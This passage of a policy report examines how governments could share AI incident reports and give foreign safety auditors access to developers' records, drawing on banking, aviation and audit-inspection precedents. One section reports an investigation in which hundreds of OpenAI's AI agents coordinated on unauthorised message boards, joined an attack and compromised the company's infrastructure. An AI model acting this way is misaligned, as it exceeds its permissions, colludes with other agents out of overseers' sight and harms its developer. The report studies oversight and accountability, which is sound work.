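Mexico, Saudi Arabia and China still had problems. Saudi Arabia required official approval for reports to foreign databases. In China, officials said there was no legal barrier but some banks disagreed, and nobody had asked the officials for consent. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) decided to treat a need for official approval as a barrier unless the authority had publicly said it would approve such reports.

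Publishing members' progress helped, but masking continued past the deadline. In March 2024 Hong Kong was still revising its list of countries whose laws justified masking, according to the HKMA's *Regulators further consult on enhancements to the OTC derivatives reporting regime* (2024).

### What the AI proposals include

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's form, which anyone could use to report an incident or a near miss. The form has 29 fields, none of them for logs. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's role, information about the sender, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the developer, and the system's name and version are optional.

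A complete OECD report could leave out which model failed and where. This makes sense when a member of the public files the report, since they may not know the version number, but a provider does know it. The framework lets governments make more fields mandatory, and they should do so for providers.

Companies use the G7's framework, which the OECD also runs, to describe how they manage risks, including their procedures for reporting incidents, but not to report the incidents themselves. Participation is voluntary, and the first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. In May 2026, *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the American campaign group CAIDP, still gave the total as 25 organisations.

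Sidhu and colleagues offer a more practical incident report form. A company files an initial report, follow-ups and a final report under one incident number, and marks details such as dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. It must give the model's name and version. The researchers assume an outside body will receive the reports and assign the numbers, but they do not say which body, or how it would share reports with other countries.

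Ezell and colleagues say that a developer's report of an incident involving an AI agent should include the exact version, the tools the agent used and, where possible, redacted logs. The developer should keep the complete logs and show them to investigators on request.

Governments also need to decide which incidents to share. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied a set of criteria to ten cases. Five qualified for international coordination, two for a lesser alert, and three for neither. One of the five involved sexualised deepfakes that the chatbot Grok made without the consent of the people shown, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The images met the threshold only when considered together. A common report should therefore let a company combine many small harms with the same cause, as EU rules already require for banks' computer failures.

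### A report in three layers

A layered report can combine these ideas. Suppose an American provider updates its chatbot on 1 March 2027. For three weeks, the chatbot recommends a lethal dose of a heart medicine in one of every 2 million conversations. It has 50 million conversations a week, so it recommends a lethal dose about 75 times in total. One user in Germany dies, and another in Canada is poisoned but survives. The provider withdraws the update on 22 March.

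| Layer | Contents | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | Incident number, provider and model version; dates; about 75 lethal answers (estimated); one death and one poisoning (known); countries affected; whether the fault is fixed; whether it arose in internal use; a list of the logs that exist, where they are and when the provider will delete them | Every participating authority |
| Technical detail | What changed in the update; the likely cause; the model's settings; test prompts that reproduce the fault; tests of the fix | Authorities that have agreed to keep it confidential and use it only for safety |
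| Raw logs | The 75 conversations and a random sample of 15,000 others for comparison | Nobody, until an authority makes a lawful request to the provider |

The list of logs works like the masked field in a side-effect report. An authority in Canada can see that the evidence exists and when it will be deleted, so it knows what to request and by when. Like the CFTC's codes, the incident number lets authorities recognise when two reports describe the same event.

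The provider's own staff should write the test prompts in the technical layer. If those prompts make the model repeat its mistake, regulators can study the fault without reading any user's conversation. This will not always work, because a fault that appears only after a user has talked to the chatbot for weeks may be almost impossible to reproduce without that user's messages.

The provider would control the evidence against itself, so it should lodge cryptographic fingerprints of the logs when it files the report.

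The body that receives the reports does not have to be a regulator. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compare nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries, including some run by government agencies with no regulatory powers. In the United States, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots since 1976 and removes identifying details before sharing them. Pilots may be more open with NASA than with the regulator that can suspend their licences.

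### Whether EU, US and Chinese law would allow it

The basic facts cause few problems under EU law because they contain almost no personal data. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend making each category broad enough to contain several reports, so that small totals don't identify anyone. Giving the country but not the town, age or sex would usually be enough.

The technical layer may not have enough detail for the AI Office, which expects the final report to cover the actual inputs and not only prompts written by the provider's staff. German investigators might be able to read the conversation on the dead user's phone. If they can't, the provider may have to give the AI Office redacted versions of the two harmful conversations. The US Stored Communications Act may forbid that disclosure without consent.

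No American law obviously prevents the provider from sending the basic facts abroad. But the state laws on advanced models don't require it to report this incident, because the harm is too small. Unless Congress or a state created a new duty to report, American authorities would depend on the provider to report voluntarily.

A lawful request for the raw logs would be harder. Mutual legal assistance and the CLOUD Act agreements exist for criminal cases, so Canada's health regulator cannot use either to get the conversations if it wants to understand an accident and nobody suspects a crime. Annex 13 suggests a solution in which an American agency would read the logs and a Canadian representative would take part. Congress would probably have to give an agency that power.

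Litigants in an American court could also obtain the technical layer from the provider through discovery and use it as evidence. In aviation, US law bars the use of federal investigators' accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Without similar protection, a provider's lawyers may advise it to write as little as possible about the cause of an incident.

If the provider is in Hangzhou, even the basic facts may need official approval under Article 36, which might come after the foreign deadline. China could avoid the delay by publishing a standing approval for a fixed list of fields, which would also meet the FSB's test. Or the provider could file the report with a Chinese authority, which would forward the basic facts to other governments, much as national centres forward side-effect reports.

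The technical layer would be harder to share, particularly if it described a security flaw that the provider had not yet fixed. Chinese officials would probably want to review it first and might refuse to release it. The raw logs would probably stay in Hangzhou, but other countries would at least know which version was dangerous and could warn hospitals or suspend the chatbot.

### States with security interests

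A government may refuse to share even the basic facts if it thinks they would help a rival. The same model can answer medical questions and help an army choose targets, so a report about a fault could reveal a weakness in a weapon. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers could also trigger incidents to make a company disclose secrets in its report.

The simplest response is to leave military systems out. Gomez and colleagues do this by keeping the exclusions in existing laws, so their criteria excluded a case of military AI targeting without assessing the harm. The EU AI Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes. Leaving out military systems makes an agreement more likely, but governments can still object to reporting civilian incidents that involve security.

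Aviation has had this problem for decades. In January 2020 Iran's armed forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. Under Annex 13, Iran led the investigation into its own military's mistake. It sent the flight recorders to France, where experts from several countries were present when the data was read. But Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents, complained that Iran's final report did not explain why the military had fired.

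A China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people. Three years later, China had still not published a full report. Its aviation regulator reportedly refused a request for more information because disclosure could endanger national security.

The objection is partly right, because states share technical facts about sensitive accidents but often withhold the explanation. With AI, they would be most likely to withhold reports about cyberattacks and military use, which are among the most dangerous incidents. A shared database would then make these incidents look rarer than they are, and no statistical correction could reliably fix that.

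Governments could reduce the damage by sharing the technical layer of their reports only with countries that share theirs. A state that withholds details for security reasons should still give the incident number, the model version and whether the fault has been fixed. A report that said only that details were withheld would be as unhelpful as "name withheld" was to the CFTC.

Limited access to records can still help prevent accidents. Because the China Eastern aircraft was American-built, US investigators took part in the investigation and helped read its recorders. This let them look for a defect that might affect other Boeing 737s, even though China had not published its findings.

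## Access to records for safety auditors from another country

US investigators could examine the China Eastern recorders because an aircraft built by an American company had crashed. In a safety audit, someone outside the company examines a developer's models, records and safeguards, often before anything has gone wrong. A foreign auditor therefore often has no accident to justify access, and may come from a country that the developer's home state distrusts. The closest precedent is in accounting, where the United States and China spent years disputing whether American inspectors could read the files of Chinese audit firms.

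### The dispute over Chinese audit files

After the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms, both US and foreign, that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and read the working papers, which contain the evidence behind the firm's opinion. If an auditor in Shanghai accepted that a company had $200 million in the bank, the papers should show how the auditor checked.

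China forbade audit firms to give these papers to foreign regulators without approval. Under rules from 2009, Chinese officials were supposed to carry out most of any on-site inspection. In January 2014 a judge at the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), ordered a six-month suspension of the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks for withholding papers. The suspension never took effect, and a year later each firm settled for $500,000. The firms could not change Chinese law, and enforcing the suspension would have left many listed companies without an auditor.

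The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020 instead exposed listed companies to a trading ban. The PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* explains that the PCAOB must decide whether a position taken by foreign authorities prevents it from inspecting or investigating completely. Originally, if the PCAOB found this three years in a row, the SEC had to ban trading in the shares of companies that used the affected auditors. Congress later shortened the period to two years. The PCAOB made its first such finding in December 2021, for mainland China and Hong Kong.

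On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry, which National Law Review described as a first step towards inspections that met US requirements. The PCAOB would choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers, keep the information it needed, and interview anyone involved in the audits. The Chinese regulator described more restricted access, saying the Americans would get the papers through Chinese officials, who would also take part in the interviews. Two weeks earlier, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, had announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which may have made the agreement easier for Beijing to accept.

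More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting the mainland affiliate of KPMG and the Hong Kong affiliate of PwC. In December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had secured complete access for the first time, and its *FACT SHEET* (2022) credited the leverage provided by the new law. Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms* reported that this potentially saved hundreds of Chinese companies from delisting.

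The PCAOB's chair warned that access was not "a clean bill of health" for the firms, in a statement reproduced by Caproasia. Inspectors had found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they reviewed, meaning that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions, not that the companies' accounts were false. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*. Two PwC affiliates paid $7 million of this after staff shared answers to internal training tests.

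The PCAOB does not appear to have reported blocked access in China since 2022. If it reported blocked access two years in a row, the trading ban would again become mandatory.

### How Europe let the inspectors in

Many European countries also refused the PCAOB access at first. EU law allowed audit papers to go to a foreign regulator only if that regulator protected them adequately and cooperated in return, but American law prevented the PCAOB from sharing its confidential inspection material with foreign regulators. Congress lifted that restriction in 2010, and the European Commission recognised the PCAOB as an adequate recipient the same year.

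National regulators then signed agreements with the PCAOB. They usually inspect firms jointly with the PCAOB and control the transfer of papers. Separate data protection terms limit how the PCAOB can use personal data, such as the names of a client's employees, and with whom it can share that data. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board reviewed such terms between the PCAOB and France's audit regulator.

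These arrangements have not prevented tough enforcement. In April 2024 the PCAOB fined KPMG's Dutch firm a record $25 million over cheating on training tests.

Under the GDPR, public authorities can transfer personal data under an arrangement between them, if it gives people enforceable rights and a data protection authority approves it. This approach would suit AI regulators that already trust each other, and the AI Office could seek similar terms with an American agency. A private auditor could not use such an arrangement and would normally need a contract with approved safeguards instead.

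### What a safety auditor needs to see

The PCAOB mainly needed one type of record. An AI auditor needs several, and different laws can block each of them:

| What the auditor needs | Personal data | Trade secrets | Security-sensitive material |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, including a version with weaker safeguards | Usually little | Yes, especially its parameters and code | Yes, if it can help with cyberattacks or weapons |
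| Transcripts of the developer's own tests | Usually none | Yes, since a model's reasoning can reveal how the company trained it | Yes, for hacking and weapons tests |
| Samples of real use | A great deal | Sometimes, in business customers' prompts | Sometimes |
| Incident records | Often, about users and victims | Sometimes | Yes, if they describe unfixed flaws |
| Interviews with staff | Some | Yes | Sometimes |

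The GDPR applies to personal data, as does the US Stored Communications Act if it covers chatbots. The US rule on bulk sensitive data could also prevent a provider from hiring a Chinese auditor to read Americans' conversations.

Protecting trade secrets is mainly up to the company. It can show them to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, and a regulator with the right powers can demand them even if the company objects.

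Access to security-sensitive material depends more on the developer's home state. American export controls can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even inside the United States. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, which requires approval before data is given to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body, could block an auditor who works for the AI Office. A private auditor from Singapore is not obviously such a body, so a developer in Hangzhou might be able to show that auditor records it could not send to the AI Office. Export and state secrecy rules would still apply, and the developer would need approval if it knew that the auditor would pass the records to a regulator.

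Testing the model remotely is usually easiest. An auditor in Munich can write their own prompts and keep a log of the answers in Germany, so no user's conversation has to leave the company. But new tests can't show whether the company noticed a dangerous fault before release. To find that out, the auditor needs the company's old test transcripts and interviews with its staff.

Real conversations can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. Software in a sealed computing environment could count some of these faults without showing the auditor any conversations, but the auditor would still have to either trust the company to supply the right logs or have a way to check that it did.

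### Who can audit an AI developer today

The EU's AI Office has some of the strongest legal powers of access. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if that information isn't enough to judge the provider's compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

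Articles 91 and 92 do not let the AI Office search a company's premises the way Commission inspectors searched Nuctech's Polish and Dutch subsidiaries, so the AI Office depends on the provider to find the relevant records. Its powers are still unusual. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the non-EU jurisdictions they studied legally required model developers to have their models evaluated, and that almost none of the evaluation bodies there had the power to act on their own findings.

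The United States relies on voluntary commitments. An executive order of June 2026 invites companies to let the government review advanced models. According to PPC Land, it allows 30 days for a review, down from 90 in an earlier draft. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI).

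*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord under which each company should have four layers of control: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for completing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

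The auditor is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the text reported in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). That is narrower than assessing whether the model is safe. If a company intends to review 1% of its agents' test runs and does so, the control is operating as intended, even if an unreviewed run includes a break-in. Much will depend on the standards, which the companies are setting themselves.

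Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, so the same arrangement does not make the AI audits worthless. But Congress created the PCAOB because investors needed someone to check financial auditors, and the accord has no equivalent. The reported text also gives foreign regulators no right to see the audit results.

National AI institutes can already test models together. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, with the companies' permission. An international network of institutes has also run joint exercises, the first on Meta's Llama 3.1. Llama is an open-weight model, so each institute could run its own copy, and the institutes wrote their own test questions. This avoided most of the legal problems with logs, but the institutes learned nothing about Meta's internal records.

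The network's founding members did not include China, but there is some interest in wider cooperation. A November 2026 report by Qiao and colleagues, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei as well as Western institutions, calls for evaluations whose results countries can compare and review, and for coordinated checks on whether developers keep their safety commitments. However, the report does not represent any government's position, and countries would find it much easier to agree on test methods than on access to records.

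### What METR could see at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident is a good test of voluntary access. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They describe their findings and working conditions in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

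OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. It also supplied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning, and said it had not redacted them. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

For their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That was a reasonable way to find the attackers, but it could not show how many other agents had seen the message board without joining the attack. After the investigators described the gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied a larger set covering agents that had interacted with the board. The investigators then estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the board and 700 had joined the attack.

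To check that the larger set was reasonably complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They concluded that agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor can use this check elsewhere if two sets of records describe the same events and the company did not prepare both for the audit.

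Other evidence was unavailable or outside the agreed scope:

- **The main model.** An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. The investigators could not query it, and OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model.
- **OpenAI's systems.** The investigators had to ask staff for data and could not search for it themselves.
- **Earlier and later events.** OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise its own infrastructure after 13 July.
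- **The company's response.** The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent another incident.

OpenAI could also remove almost any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how it had trained the main model. The stated reason was intellectual property. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

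METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though copies of that model made up about 5% of the attacking agents. METR found no specific case in which the model lied about the transcripts, but could not rule it out. A future auditor would do better to use another developer's model as well, though that might mean sending the transcripts to a competitor of the company being audited.

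METR also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. This pressure is hard to avoid when access depends on an invitation. According to The Decoder, METR had proposed in July that companies systematically log such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation.

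No foreign law or privacy rule seems to have caused the main restrictions, because the records came from internal tests that involved no customers, and an American organisation was examining an American company. A European auditor would probably have faced the same restrictions, and possibly export controls as well.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

About five weeks after METR published its report, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the incident, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

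OpenAI says an investigation found the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. The company said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

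The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. He says "talking to METR was my job". Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her the access for recruitment, and she had asked for it to be removed when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three said they feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

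OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The company may have had legitimate reasons, possibly different ones, for dismissing the three employees. But even justified dismissals could make other employees more cautious with auditors if they don't know which disclosures broke the rules.

A developer could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing, before an audit starts, what its staff may discuss and who decides in doubtful cases. The law offers limited help. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company, but its list of recipients does not include foreign regulators or private auditors such as METR.

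### What could replace the threat of delisting

The threat of delisting worked partly because it affected hundreds of companies and American capital was hard to replace. This gave the Chinese government, which controlled access to the files, a strong reason to compromise. The law also set a specific consequence and left time to negotiate.

Existing AI audits are much weaker on most of these points:

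| | PCAOB inspections in Hong Kong | METR at OpenAI | EU AI Office | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to examine? | PCAOB | OpenAI set the limits; METR could request more data | AI Office | Not stated |
| Can the auditor interview staff? | Yes, anyone involved in the audits | Yes, nine researchers spoke to METR in depth | No express power in Articles 91 and 92 | Not stated |
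| What if the company refuses? | A trading ban, if foreign authorities block access for long enough | No legal consequence | Fines, and possibly restrictions on the model | No legal consequence |

The EU's main leverage is access to its market. An American provider that earned €50 billion a year, €4 billion of it in the EU, could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €1.5 billion, for refusing an information request. Losing the European market would cost it €4 billion in revenue every year, so it would have a strong reason to cooperate unless the US government stopped it from doing so.

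A Chinese developer with €20 million in European revenue might leave the EU market, particularly if it could lose its Chinese licence for sending records abroad. The Chinese government would have little reason to change its rules for one chatbot. If the model were open-weight, Europeans could keep using copies after the developer had left. The EU could pressure cloud hosts to stop offering an unaudited model, but not everyone who had already downloaded it.

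Researchers disagree about how much influence the European market has over AI developers. Schwab and colleagues describe the argument that companies can sell the same model everywhere while giving only European customers the full safety documents. Others reply that the measures in the EU code apply to the model itself, and changing it for each market would be expensive. Both could be right, since European rules may lead a company to test its model more thoroughly for everyone while an auditor in Canada still has no right to see the results.

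The United States could make exports of advanced AI chips conditional on safety audits. This would affect many Chinese developers at once, as the delisting law did. But China could respond by relying more on its own chips, and might see the audits as an attempt to learn military or commercial secrets. American developers would suspect Chinese auditors of the same. An offer of mutual access, like the one that opened European audit files to the PCAOB, might therefore work better than a threat, at least for less sensitive records.

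The two governments could start with a small reciprocal trial. An auditor acceptable to both would choose a sample of test transcripts from one developer in each country and read them under the same conditions. The transcripts could come from medical tests, which contain no customers' conversations and are less likely than hacking tests to reveal security flaws. Each home government would approve the types of record in advance, and the auditor would report only whether the developer's published safety results matched the transcripts. The trial would not cover the most dangerous capabilities, but it would show whether an auditor could choose and read a foreign developer's records without waiting for permission each time.
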